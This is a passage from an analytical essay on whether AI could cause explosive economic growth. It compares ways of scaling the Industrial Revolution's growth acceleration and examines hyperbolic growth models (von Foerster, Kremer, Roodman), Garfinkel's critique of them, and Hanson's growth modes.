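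The contrast is less surprising given that ten times 0.07% is only 0.7%, an increase in output that any decent harvest could bring. Ten times a modern average of 2% is 20%, far more than a rich country grows in an ordinary good year. People in the 1700s had no growth statistics, but they had lived through many years as good as the average year of the late nineteenth century. Nobody in a frontier economy today has similar experience of 20% growth, so Clancy considers the analogy between disbelief then and disbelief now misleading.

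The second part of the essay bases the standard-deviation rule on this contrast. Clancy describes the resulting growth in frontier economies as meaningfully faster than today's but far short of a tenfold increase.

An answer of 2.8% turns a British rise of 0.95 percentage points into a modern rise of 0.8 points from a baseline of 2%. For both rises to be the same number of standard deviations, the modern standard deviation must be about 84% of the past one. That ratio depends on the years and countries a forecaster uses to measure each standard deviation, and the historical record allows a rough check.

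### Good years cancelled by bad ones

Pre-industrial growth averaged almost nothing, but it was rarely close to nothing in any given year. Broadberry and Wallis (2017), in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long Run Economic Performance*, separated the years in which output per person rose from the years in which it fell. Long-run growth is then

g = f₊ × g₊ + f₋ × g₋

where f₊ is the share of years with growth, g₊ is average growth in those years, and f₋ and g₋ are the same quantities for years in which the economy shrank.

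The table applies this to Britain. The first column combines the seven shorter periods that Broadberry and Wallis report between 1270 and 1650, weighted by length.

| Britain, output per person | 1270–1650 | 1870–1910 | 1950–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of years with growth | 53% | 60% | 86% |
| Average change in growing years | +4.85% | +2.37% | +2.61% |
| Average change in shrinking years | −5.35% | −1.25% | −0.96% |
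| Average over all years | 0.05% | 0.92% | 2.12% |

In the medieval and early modern period, growth in a typical growing year was about twice as fast as in a typical growing year in the late nineteenth century. It was also about 70 times the long-run average of 0.07%, which strongly supports Clancy's first claim. But growing years added about 2.57 percentage points a year to the long-run average, and shrinking years subtracted 2.52. The baseline in the acceleration argument is the small difference between these two numbers.

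A small change in the balance between growing and shrinking years could therefore produce a large acceleration factor. Suppose five years in every hundred had switched from shrinking to growing, while the growth rates of the average growing year and the average shrinking year stayed the same. Long-run growth would have risen roughly tenfold, from about 0.05% to about 0.57% a year.

Broadberry and Wallis conclude that long-run growth improved mainly because economies shrank less often and by less, while growth in years of expansion usually slowed. From 1700–1750 to 1800–1870, average British growth rose from 0.23% to 0.79% a year, even though average growth in years of expansion fell from 4.76% to 3.00%. The share of years in which the economy shrank fell from 50% to 39%, and the average contraction fell from 4.31% to 2.73%.

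Broadberry and Wallis found the same pattern across countries in data on 141 economies since 1950. The richest countries grew in about 84% of years and the poorest in 62%, but in the years when they grew, poor countries grew faster than rich ones. The later journal version, *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance* (2025), kept the main conclusion.

If growth accelerated because economies shrank less, rich countries have little room to repeat it. British output per person fell in only 14% of years between 1950 and 2008. If it had instead grown in those years at the average rate of the growing years, overall growth would have been 2.61% a year rather than 2.12%. In the United States, the same change would have raised growth from 2.04% to 2.77%. Growth of 10% or 30% would require much faster growth in the years when output rises, and nineteenth-century Britain is not a precedent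 for that.

This is a stronger objection to multiplying by 15 than the size of the answer, but the formula is an accounting identity and cannot show what caused the change. If an economy's underlying trend rose from 0.07% to 1% a year while the random swings around it became much smaller, growth in its growing years would be slower, because fewer of them would be lucky harvests or rebounds from disaster. Shrinking years would become rarer and milder. The figures would look much like Britain's, although the important change was the faster trend. This objection follows from the arithmetic and does not come from a published critic, and the table alone cannot settle it.

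### Growth that lasted

One good year is a poor comparison for a permanent rise in growth. Someone who had seen many years of 5% growth, each followed by a year of 5% decline, could still have found it unbelievable that incomes would double in a lifetime and keep rising. Clancy's first claim therefore needs evidence about growth over longer periods.

In *Seven centuries of European economic growth and decline*, Fouquet and Broadberry (2015) used annual estimates for England, Holland, Italy, Spain, Sweden and Portugal to measure how much of each century a country spent in a run of four consecutive years with growth of at least 1.5%. The share was between 1% and 2.3% in every century before 1800, then rose to 5.3% in the nineteenth century and 40% in the twentieth. By this test, sustained growth was so rare before the Industrial Revolution that an observer in the 1700s had little reason to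 expect it.

Longer periods give a different impression, because incomes could rise a great deal over several decades even with frequent bad years along the way. Fouquet and Broadberry identify these major episodes before 1700:

| Country | Period | Rise in output per person | Compound growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy (centre and north) | 1350–1420 | 40% | 0.5% |
| Holland | 1505–1595 | 70% | 0.6% |
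| Sweden | 1600–1650 | 41% | 0.7% |
| England | 1650–1700 | More than 50% | At least 0.8% |

The annual rates in the table are calculated from the total rises. Fouquet and Broadberry give annual rates of 0.8% for Italy and 1.3% for Holland, which are too high for total rises of 40% over 70 years and 70% over 90 years.

England's episode matters most here. Broadberry and Wallis put average British growth between 1650 and 1700 at 1.07% a year, slightly above the 1.02% of 1850 to 1913, even though the economy shrank in 44% of the years between 1650 and 1700. Britain therefore grew at 15 times its long-run average for half a century, just after Clancy's baseline period ends. No frontier economy has grown at 30% for even one year in modern peacetime, let alone fifty. Measured over fifty years, the contrast between the two eras is even greater than in Clancy's comparison of single years.

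However, part of England's growth was recovery. Output per person had fallen by 0.31% a year in the previous half-century, which included the Civil War, and growth over the whole seventeenth century averaged only about 0.4% a year. The population was stagnant after 1650. Fouquet and Broadberry date modern growth in Britain from after 1700, when population and income per person began to rise together.

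Other countries lost much of what they gained. Italy had three declines of around 20% and took more than 400 years to return to its mid-fifteenth-century income. Portugal's output per person fell by roughly 40% in the first half of the sixteenth century, and Sweden's fell by almost 30% in three decades of the early eighteenth. Across the six countries, Fouquet and Broadberry count 47 downturns before 1800 and eight afterwards, defining a downturn as three consecutive years of decline by more than 1.5%. Until the eighteenth century, no two of the six had a major growth episode at the same time, which helps explain why growth averaged over many countries and centuries looks flat.

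These episodes support one half of the sceptical case and weaken the other. Europe had already seen growth of about 1% a year before industrialisation, so the nineteenth-century rate was less of a departure than a factor of 15 implies. But nobody in 1700 could point to a country that had kept growing at that rate for two centuries, so it would have been hard to believe that such growth could last that long.

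### Putting numbers into the standard-deviation rule

Broadberry and Wallis do not report standard deviations, but their averages for growing and shrinking years set a minimum. If every growing year had exactly the average growth for such years, and every shrinking year the average decline, the standard deviation would be

s = √(f₊ × f₋) × (g₊ − g₋)

For Britain from 1270 to 1650, this gives √(0.53 × 0.47) × 10.2, or about 5.1 percentage points. The true figure is higher because growth rates also varied among the growing years and among the shrinking years. The same formula gives minimums of 1.2 points for the UK and 1.6 for the United States between 1950 and 2008.

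Britain's acceleration of 0.95 percentage points, from 0.07% to 1.02%, was thus less than a fifth of the past standard deviation. If annual fluctuations were independent, an observer would have needed more than a century of annual data to tell the two rates apart with reasonable confidence.

The next table is illustrative. It starts from 2%, uses these minimum estimates, and shows how the answer depends on which periods a forecaster uses to measure variation.

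| Past variation | Modern variation | Resulting growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Britain 1270–1650 (5.1 points) | UK 1950–2008 (1.2 points) | 2.2% |
| Britain 1270–1650 (5.1 points) | US 1950–2008 (1.6 points) | 2.3% |
| Britain 1750–1800 (2.2 points) | US 1950–2008 (1.6 points) | 2.7% |
| Britain 1270–1650 (5.1 points) | US 1910–1950 (6.2 points) | 3.2% |
| Britain 1750–1800 (2.2 points) | US 1910–1950 (6.2 points) | 4.7% |

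Clancy's 2.8% is close to the result of using British variation from just before industrialisation and American variation since 1950. Using variation from the full medieval period gives a lower figure, and using American variation from the years of the world wars and the Great Depression gives a higher one.

All the results are far below 10%. For the rule to give 20% a year, modern growth would have to vary about 19 times as much as past growth did, but in peacetime it varies less. So Clancy's broad conclusion does not depend on the exact inputs. Under the rule, repeating the British acceleration would add at most a few percentage points to annual growth.

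### What the standard deviation includes

The case for accepting the rule is weaker because its result depends on how erratic each economy was, and economies can be erratic for reasons unrelated to their long-run growth. The objections below come from applying the rule to the historical data, and none is a published reply to Clancy.

Much of the past variation came from farming. Between 1550 and 1600, British agricultural output rose by an average of 17.8% in growing years and fell by an average of 15.1% in shrinking years, while services moved by about 1% in either direction. Broadberry and Wallis recalculated growth in total output between 1270 and 1348 using Britain's 1841 mix of farming, industry and services. The contributions of growing and shrinking years both fell by about a quarter, but average growth rose only from 0.16% to 0.19% a year.

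A country could therefore reduce its standard deviation considerably by moving people out of farming. Under Clancy's rule, an acceleration counts for more when past growth varied less. The rule would therefore give different forecasts for today from two countries with identical accelerations if one had depended more on the weather.

Measurement error has the same effect. Fouquet and Broadberry warn that the early series are volatile partly because of the methods used to construct them. Historians could add up England's output from manorial accounts, farmers' inventories and trade records, but for Italy and Spain they had to estimate farm output from a model of what people would have bought, and industry and services from indirect signs such as the size of towns.

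In the resulting series for the half-century after the Black Death, growth averaged 6.45% in Britain and 1.30% in Spain in the years when each economy grew. Differences in method probably explain some of the gap, though Spain's economy may really have been that much steadier. The minimum estimates of variation over those years are about 5.8 percentage points for Britain and 1.7 for Spain. Scaling the same 0.95-point acceleration to modern American variation gives a growth forecast of 2.3% with the British figure and 2.9% with the Spanish one. Errors in the medieval data make past growth look more erratic and so lower the forecast, but they aren't a good reason to expect less from AI.

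If a past acceleration is applied today as a number of standard deviations, a calmer economy gets a lower forecast. The United States has had larger swings than the UK since 1950, so the rule predicts slightly more from the same technology there. In their 2025 version, Broadberry and Wallis list stabilisation policy (government efforts to soften recessions) among the main reasons economies shrink less than they used to. If central banks got better at preventing recessions, the predicted effect of AI would fall, and a severe financial crisis would raise it, even if AI itself hadn't changed.

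Annual variation is also a poor measure for judging a permanent change, because single-year swings largely cancel out over time. A shift that is tiny relative to annual variation can be very large relative to the variation in long-run averages. The seven British averages between 1270 and 1650 range from −0.31% to 0.64% a year, with a standard deviation of about 0.29 percentage points. The acceleration was more than three of these standard deviations, so it would have surprised someone who knew the previous four centuries well, even though it was less than a fifth of a standard deviation of annual growth.

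This correction changes the forecast surprisingly little. US growth averaged 1.77% a year from 1870 to 1910, 1.64% from 1910 to 1950 and 2.04% from 1950 to 2008. These averages varied even less than Britain's long-run averages once did. The standard deviation of the US averages is about 0.2 percentage points, so an acceleration of just over three standard deviations would raise growth from 2% to about 2.7%. Three observations are far too few for a reliable standard deviation, but the rough result suggests that using single years is not the only reason Clancy's answer is low.

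The rule is better for comparing how surprising accelerations should be than for predicting what a new technology will do. Clancy makes a good case that growth of 20% or 30% would stand out from modern experience far more than growth of 1% stood out from experience before 1700. But the steadiness of American growth since 1870 reflects the causes at work in that period, so it is a reason to expect a limited effect from AI only if AI works through similar causes.

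### Dividing by almost nothing

The ratio has the opposite fault of ignoring variation, and its result depends almost entirely on a baseline close to zero. As the medieval income data showed, errors in the 0.07% baseline alone can double the ratio or reduce it by a third. The choice of years matters even more, because the baseline is what remains after large gains and losses have mostly cancelled out.

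In the next table, growth after the takeoff stays at 1.02% and today's baseline at 2%. Only the British period used for the earlier growth rate changes, with rates taken from Broadberry and Wallis.

| Earlier period | Growth per year | Result by ratio | Result by difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1270–1348 | 0.04% | 51% | 3.0% |
| 1348–1400 | 0.64% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| 1450–1500 | 0.02% | 102% | 3.0% |
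| 1600–1650 | −0.31% | −6.6% | 3.3% |

The last row makes no sense as a forecast, because an economy that went from shrinking to growing has a negative acceleration factor, and multiplying 2% growth by it gives a permanent collapse. A longer baseline period avoids such results, which is a good reason to prefer the 400-year average. But that average is still close to zero, and there is no clear threshold above which a growth rate is safe to divide by.

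The difference rule's answer barely depends on the choice of period. Changing the earlier growth rate from 0.02% to 0.07% changes it by 0.05 percentage points, while the ratio rule's answer falls from 102% to 29%. If robustness to bad data were the only test, forecasters should always use the difference rule.

The drawback of subtraction is that it treats every rise of 0.95 percentage points as equivalent. In Britain, such a rise cut the doubling time of incomes from about 1,000 years to about 69. Few people would call the same rise another industrial revolution in a country already growing at 9.5% a year, as China did for four decades. It would take growth to 10.45% and shorten the doubling time by about eight months.

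### Speeding up or adding on

Whether to multiply or add depends on how the new technology produces growth. A ratio is the natural scaling rule if growth comes from a stream of improvements that each raise output by the same percentage, and the technology makes them arrive more often. For example, if four improvements a year each raise output by 0.5%, growth is about 2%. A technology that made improvements arrive ten times as often would raise growth to roughly 22% with compounding. If growth had started at 0.2%, the same technology would have raised it to about 2%.

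Now suppose the technology adds a new source of growth to the old ones. If the old sources keep contributing 2% a year and the new one contributes 1%, growth is about 3%. A difference is then the right measure, however much the old sources contribute.

These possibilities are hard to tell apart using British history, because the old growth rate was so low. Clark, in *The Industrial Revolution*, describes the growth of efficiency in successful economies as rising from close to zero to close to 1% a year. That rise could have come from a new source of growth worth one percentage point, or from a fifteenfold speeding-up of whatever had produced the earlier 0.07%. Starting from today's baseline of 2%, the first would give about 3% and the second about 29%.

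Knowing what caused a past acceleration is therefore more useful than measuring its growth rates more precisely. *Explosive growth from substitution* similarly argues for identifying the mechanism behind the Industrial Revolution and then estimating how far it operates today. AI could plausibly work either way. Systems that carry out research might increase the rate at which improvements arrive across the whole economy, whereas systems that only make office work cheaper would probably add a large gain to the existing trend while businesses adopted them.

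Another way to compare the rules is by how well they would have predicted later growth. An observer in 1913 who expected the British acceleration to repeat itself would have forecast growth of about 15% a year by ratio, 1.97% by difference and, using British variation from 1870 to 1910, about 1.4% by standard deviations. Between 1950 and 2008, output per person grew by 2.12% a year in the UK and 2.04% in the United States, very close to the forecast by difference.

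The difference rule would have done badly one step earlier. On Halperin's rounded figures, growth rose from 0.01% to 0.1% a year around 1750. Adding another 0.09 percentage points predicts 0.19% for the next era, while multiplying by ten again predicts 1%, the rate Halperin gives from 1870. Each rule therefore succeeds on one transition, and two transitions, one of them based on very rough numbers, are not enough to choose between the rules.

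In Davidson's figures for gross world product, growth passed 0.03%, then 0.3%, then 3%. These thresholds are ten times apart because Davidson chose them that way, so they are not further evidence for using a ratio. Any quantity that rises from 0.03 to 3 passes through 0.3, whether it accelerates smoothly, jumps or stalls for centuries in between. The figures do show that the second tenfold rise was much faster, taking about 500 years compared with about 6,400 for the first.

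## Is long-run growth one continuously accelerating curve?

All three scaling rules need a normal growth rate for the period before the takeoff and another for today. Some economists and forecasters doubt that growth has ever had a normal rate. They think the world economy's growth rate has risen with its size for thousands of years, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. If this pattern describes history well, the Industrial Revolution was one stretch of a much longer curve, and a forecaster can extend that curve without choosing a baseline or a precedent.

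### Doomsday in 2026

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, proposed such a curve for world population in 1960. Biologists usually assumed that growth slows as a population gets larger, because its members compete for food and space. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that humans might be an exception, since people can communicate and work together against natural hazards. They collected 24 population estimates from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this formula:

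N = 179 billion ÷ τ^0.99

where N is world population and τ is the number of years left until a fixed date. With the exponent so close to 1, population roughly doubles each time the remaining years halve, and it becomes infinite when they run out. The formula matched the estimates with a typical error of about 7%. The best-fitting date was late 2026, give or take five and a half years.

The paper's title gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, explains the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen (quoted in Gibbs, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, 2026). Von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to intervene, according to Rocha's *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026). A month before the date, world population was about 8.3 billion, according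 to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

The curve therefore no longer fit population by 2026. It could still fit the two thousand years before 1960 well, and economists later found a reason why it might.

### From people to ideas and back

The economist Michael Kremer gave that reason in a 1993 paper. *A note on historical economic growth*, by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy, summarises the loop as "more ideas → more output → more people → more ideas".

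Any number of people can use the same idea at once, unlike land or tools. If one farmer finds a better way to rotate crops, every other farmer can copy it. If everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, a population of 200 million has twice as many ideas a year as one of 100 million, and technology improves twice as fast. Before the industrial era, most of the extra output went into feeding more children, so population grew in step with technology. A population twice as large would therefore have grown at twice the percentage rate.

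A more general version of the loop allows the effect of size to be weaker or stronger:

g = s·y^B

where g is the growth rate, y is the size of the population or economy, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. If B is 0, size makes no difference and growth is steady. If B is 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. If B is 0.55, doubling the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%.

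Any value of B above zero takes the economy to infinity at a finite date. Since g depends on y^B, the growth rate itself grows at a rate of B·g. It follows that 1/g falls by exactly B every year. If it starts at 1/g, it reaches zero after

1 ÷ (B·g) years

and growth is then infinite. With growth of 3% a year, 1/g is 33.3. If B is 0.55, it takes about 61 years to fall to zero.

Infinitely many doublings fit into those 61 years because each takes about 68% as long as the one before. The first takes 19 years, the second 13, the third 9 and the fourth 6. The table follows the same economy along the curve.

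| Growth per year | Years from now | Size of economy (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 1 |
| 6% | 30 | 3.5 |
| 15% | 48 | 19 |
| 30% | 55 | 66 |
| 100% | 59 | 590 |

On this curve, growth becomes ten times faster when the economy is about 66 times larger, since 66^0.55 is about 10. Growth reaches 30% a year only six years before output becomes infinite, so the economy spends very little time in the range that most forecasts of explosive growth describe.

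The date depends heavily on both inputs. If B were 1, infinity would be 33 years away, and if B were 0.1, it would be 333 years away. If world growth had slowed to 2%, the 61 years would become 91, so a forecaster who starts from current growth still has to decide which rate to treat as current.

### Roodman's version with random shocks

In these terms, von Foerster's formula has a B of about 1.01. Kremer used population estimates going back a million years and got 1.22 for the period up to 1960, with a standard error of 0.11. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the equation to GWP and found a much weaker effect of size on growth.

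His preferred data begin in 10,000 BCE, with four million people living on $400 a year each, and end in 2019, with GWP of $73.6 trillion in 1990 dollars. He took most of the population figures before 1500 from McEvedy and Jones and most of the incomes from Maddison. For dates before 1500 without an income estimate, he assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. He gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones. After 1950 he used roughly one observation per decade so that business cycles would not distort the long-run estimate.

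Roodman's main innovation was to let small random shocks arrive continuously and feed into later growth, using mathematics similar to that used for pricing financial options. Kremer had added a separate random error to each period. But on this theory, a plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, which alters growth for centuries afterwards.

Roodman explains the results in plainer terms in a companion article, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Simulated histories that start from the same point in 10,000 BCE diverge widely. One of the twenty he plotted reaches infinity by 3000 BCE, and others still have not by 5000 CE. Actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

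Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and his statistical test rejects steady growth. In his simulations starting from 2019, the median date of infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. The chance of never reaching infinity is about 1 in 10^69. That figure depends on the equation being correct, and Roodman notes that his simulations leave out uncertainty about that.

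Roodman's date of 2047 is 28 years after 2019, less than half of the 61 years in the example above, although B is the same. His date is earlier because growth in his model depends only on the size of the economy, not on how fast it has been growing recently. For the 2019 economy, his fitted equation gives growth of about 7% a year, but actual growth in the 2010s was 3.6%. So the 2047 date already assumes that growth will about double.

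### Where the curve misses

The next table compares actual growth in each period of Roodman's data with the growth his equation implies, given the size of the economy at the start of that period. Both columns are calculated from his published figures.

| Period | Actual GWP growth per year | Growth implied at start of period |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.16% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 0.21% |
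| 1500–1700 | 0.19% | 0.33% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52% | 0.40% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84% | 0.56% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 1950–1970 | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| 1970–1990 | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| 1990–2010 | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6% | 6.0% |

The growth rate was below the curve until about 1700, above it for nearly three centuries, and below it again after 1990. From 1500–1700 to 1870–1913, the economy became about five times larger and the growth rate rose elevenfold, whereas a B of 0.55 implies a rise of only two and a half times. Between the 1960s and the 2010s, the economy grew about sixfold, but the growth rate fell from 5.0% to 3.6%. The average B of 0.55 therefore combines a period of much faster acceleration with half a century in which growth did not accelerate.

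Roodman tested whether growth follows a single curve by fitting his model only to data up to 1700 and simulating the next 120 years. Actual gross world product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. When he repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, adding the intervening data each time, output was again above the 90th percentile. The four most recent observations, from 1990 onwards, were all low relative to the model's predictions. If the model were right, high and low results would come in no particular order, but a formal test in Roodman's technical paper rejects this. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

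That is a serious problem for anyone who sees the Industrial Revolution as an ordinary part of the curve. Still, Roodman calls the model "the best statistical representation I have seen of world economic history". A curve that fits the data closely over twelve thousand years can be off by a factor of two or three for a century, which is longer than most forecasts cover.

The model also fits output per person much less well. When Roodman fitted it to world income per person, and to incomes in France as a stand-in for the technological frontier, the typical simulated history reached infinity by about 6600 BCE. Living standards stayed flat for too long and then rose too suddenly for such a simple curve. The hyperbola therefore applies to total output and cannot replace the British baseline of 0.07%.

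### What to make of infinity

Output cannot become infinite, and Roodman does not expect it to. He treats the infinity as a sign that the equation omits something that matters more as growth speeds up. For example, the equation assumes new ideas spread instantly, but they take time to spread. Allowing for delays would remove the infinity, but the economy could still become very large.

Natural resources could change the result more. In one simulation, Roodman added a stock of resources that renews slowly and is used up by production. Output still took off, but the takeoff depleted the resources and output then collapsed to almost nothing. He reads the curve as evidence that the world economy is unstable, and thinks it could shoot up, crash or do both.

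He also points out that standard growth theory easily explains acceleration. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If investment doubles the first three over a generation, output doubles, and if technology doubles too, output doubles again to four. In the next generation, four times as much output pays for four times as much investment, so each input rises by four units, from two to six, and output rises to 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

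Steady-growth models avoid this by assuming that labour and technology grow at fixed rates regardless of output. Roodman considers that assumption unrealistic over thousands of years. But his alternative assumes that output can produce more of every input, including people, which has become less true since the 1960s.

### Different centuries, different dates

If growth followed a single curve, data from any period should point to roughly the same date when output would become infinite. In *Historical economic growth trends*, the research group AI Impacts checked this using De Long's estimates of world output. It found that doubling the economy multiplies the dollar amount it adds each year by between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75, which corresponds to a B of 0.5 to 0.75.

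| Period of growth | Implied date of infinity |
|---|---|
| About 0 to 500 CE | Between 1700 and 2000 |
| 500 to 1000 | Around 2100 |
| 1300 to 1950 | Late twentieth century |

Such a spread is unsurprising when early growth was so slow. With a B of 0.55, the curve reaches infinity in about 1,800 years if growth starts at 0.1% a year, and in about 3,600 years if it starts at 0.05%. No historian can measure ancient growth to within 0.05 percentage points. A supporter of the curve could even be impressed that fragments of ancient data give a date within a few centuries of the present. But a 400-year range is too wide to show whether growth will explode in the 2030s or the 2200s.

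More recent data do not settle the date either. With data up to 2000, the median date was 2031 using Roodman's own series and 2022 using De Long's. Adding the next 19 years of data to Roodman's series moved its median 16 years later, to 2047. A physics blog post, *End of the world in 2026?*, finds that von Foerster's curve also fits reasonably well if his date is moved to about 2100 and the exponent is changed to 1.17.

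Roodman's results vary less when he tests the effect of errors in the ancient data. Raising or lowering the early GWP figures by their estimated margins of error kept the median date between 2043 and 2050. But his tests changed all the early figures in the same direction, which preserved most of the curve's shape. They are therefore less informative about what would happen if some figures were too high and others too low.

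### Garfinkel's case against the curve

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel tests the claim that growth was hyperbolic from the start of farming until the twentieth century, meaning that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy. He accepts that growth increased around the Industrial Revolution but finds "very little empirical support" for a long acceleration before it.

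Much of his case concerns the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also looked at newer archaeological evidence, including radiocarbon dates, which researchers use as a rough guide to regional population. These records often show short periods of rapid growth separated by long periods without it. He judges that the better-grounded datasets conflict at least weakly with a continuously accelerating curve.

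The apparent acceleration before 1500 also depends on very few numbers. In Roodman's figures, population grew an average of 0.037% a year between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, and 0.064% a year from then until 1500. But if the population in the year 1 was 1.5 times what he assumed, the two rates become 0.041% and 0.037%, and the acceleration disappears. An error of that size is quite possible, and Maddison himself preferred higher estimates for Asia in that year.

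Garfinkel also doubts Kremer's explanation that larger populations grow faster because they produce more inventions. Early farming societies could grow by clearing more land, acquiring more draft animals, or adopting crops and livestock from their neighbours. None of these depends on a large population producing more inventions, so they give no reason to expect growth to speed up as population rises. He also finds that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if he estimates a key parameter from more recent data. He thinks a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as continuous acceleration does.

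### How large does B have to be?

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when the important question is whether B is greater than 0. With a B of 0.55, growth still accelerates and the equation still reaches infinity. A dataset could therefore rule out Kremer's version without ruling out Roodman's. Garfinkel called this a completely valid criticism.

The correction makes the theory harder to refute, because a small positive B is hard to distinguish from zero in poor data. When Garfinkel fitted the equation to population estimates up to 1700, he got a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes zero, which means steady growth, and its upper end is close to Roodman's estimate. Evidence from before the Industrial Revolution therefore does little to show whether growth was already accelerating. Most of the support for a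 positive B comes from the last three centuries, a period in which everyone agrees that growth sped up.

Roodman also objected that supporters of any curve can make it fit history by dismissing every miss as noise, so a fair comparison has to specify how large and how frequent the random shocks are. Garfinkel conceded that he had never said what would count as confirming the hypothesis. Roodman's own model falls short by the same standard, because its misses come in long runs. Roodman accepted that growth may well have accelerated in separate episodes.

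The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defended the curve as the simpler description in a reply to Garfinkel. He agreed that the population data between the year 1 and 1500 are too poor to show an acceleration, but thought that removing them mostly returns people to their starting assumptions. A curve with random shocks needs only three numbers (s, B and a measure of the shocks), while three separate eras of steady growth need five (three growth rates and the two dates when the rate changes). With more numbers to adjust, the description with separate eras should fit the data better even if it is wrong, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it.

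Christiano added that the growth rate kept rising after 1500, the period with the best data, and that a model of three steady-growth eras fits this period terribly. Garfinkel answered that a transition between eras could last several centuries and would look much like a smooth acceleration while under way. He also distrusted any attempt to describe twelve thousand years with so few numbers, given how much farming, government, energy and education changed.

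Simplicity is a reasonable tiebreaker only between theories that predict the past equally well, and Roodman's equation underestimated growth during the Industrial Revolution and overestimated it over the last thirty years, the periods with the best evidence. *A note on historical economic growth* describes the past as a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, which seems about right. The curve is a plausible summary of why growth is faster now than in 5000 BCE, but it has not been shown to predict growth over a single century.

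### Why the curve broke after 1960

Von Foerster's paper appeared just before the pattern it described ended. The world population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The population itself took longer to fall below the level his formula predicted, as a comparison with Roodman's population data shows.

| Year | Population on von Foerster's curve | Actual population |
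|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2010 | 11.2 billion | 6.9 billion |
| Late 2026 | Infinite | 8.3 billion |

In 1987, *Science* published Stuart Umpleby's article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", although population growth had been slower than the formula implied for about a decade. A chart of population or GWP can therefore appear to follow a hyperbola for years after the acceleration has stopped. Growth rates show the change sooner.

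The cause was a fall in births. Women worldwide had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to the United Nations figures that Roodman cites. In richer societies, parents have fewer children and spend more on each. One explanation is that new technology made education more valuable, so parents chose to spend on schooling rather than on having more children. Higher output still paid for more research but no longer led to a larger population.

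Falling births account for a little over half of the slowdown in world output growth, and slower growth in output per person accounts for the rest. Between the 1960s and the 2010s, population growth fell from about 1.9% to 1.2% a year, and growth in output per person fell from about 3.0% to 2.4%. The slowdown followed a period when growth was far above the curve, so part of it may have been a return towards the curve, though by the 2010s growth was well below it.

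AI Impacts considers it unclear whether the earlier acceleration came from a larger economy or a larger population. If it came from population, the slowdown should last, because birth rates fall reliably as countries become rich. Even a large rise in births would have limited effect, since people take decades to grow up. An economy that doubled its workforce every few years would need a source of workers other than births.

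Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion because it could free the feedback loop between ideas and output from its dependence on births. If machines could do the work of people, including research, more output could pay for more computers, which would produce more ideas and so more output.

Restoring the loop would not by itself produce the growth that some forecasters expect in the 2030s. Starting from 3% growth with a B of 0.55, the economy would take about 55 years to reach 30%. Getting there in ten years would require a B of about 3, more than five times Roodman's estimate. Even if growth first jumped to the 7% that his equation implied for 2019, reaching 30% would take roughly another 20 years. Anyone forecasting 30% growth by the mid-2030s therefore has to assume that AI would make the loop run much faster than it ever did with people.

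## Is it instead a series of separate growth eras, and what would the next one look like?

A series of separate eras, each with a roughly constant growth rate, might fit the Industrial Revolution and the decades since 1960 better than a single accelerating curve. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Hanson (1998) built a formal model of these eras, which he called growth modes, and used it to forecast the next one. In his preferred version, the world economy would then double about every two weeks.

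### Adding up exponentials

Hanson started from De Long's estimates of world output and expressed them as the number of people that output could support at subsistence. For the period before 10,000 BCE, he used two newer population estimates of about 10,000 people in 2,000,000 BCE and about half a million in 750,000 BCE. This gave him 54 data points.

He then treated world output as the sum of several sectors, each growing at a constant percentage rate:

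Y(t) = A₁·2^(t/D₁) + A₂·2^(t/D₂) + …

where D is a sector's doubling time and A its size at a chosen starting date. A small, fast sector hardly affects the total for a long time and then takes it over. Suppose an old sector of size 1,000 doubles every 900 years and a new one of size 1 doubles every 15. After 150 years the old sector has reached 1,122 and the new one 1,024. After 300 years the old one has reached 1,260 and the new one more than a million, so the whole economy now grows at nearly the new sector's rate.

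Four such terms fitted the data with an average error of 1.8%. The best-fitting hyperbola had an error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest | Growth compared with the mode before | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – | About 16 |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 150 times as fast | 8.7 |
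| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 270 times | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 15 times | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4 times | More than 6.3 |

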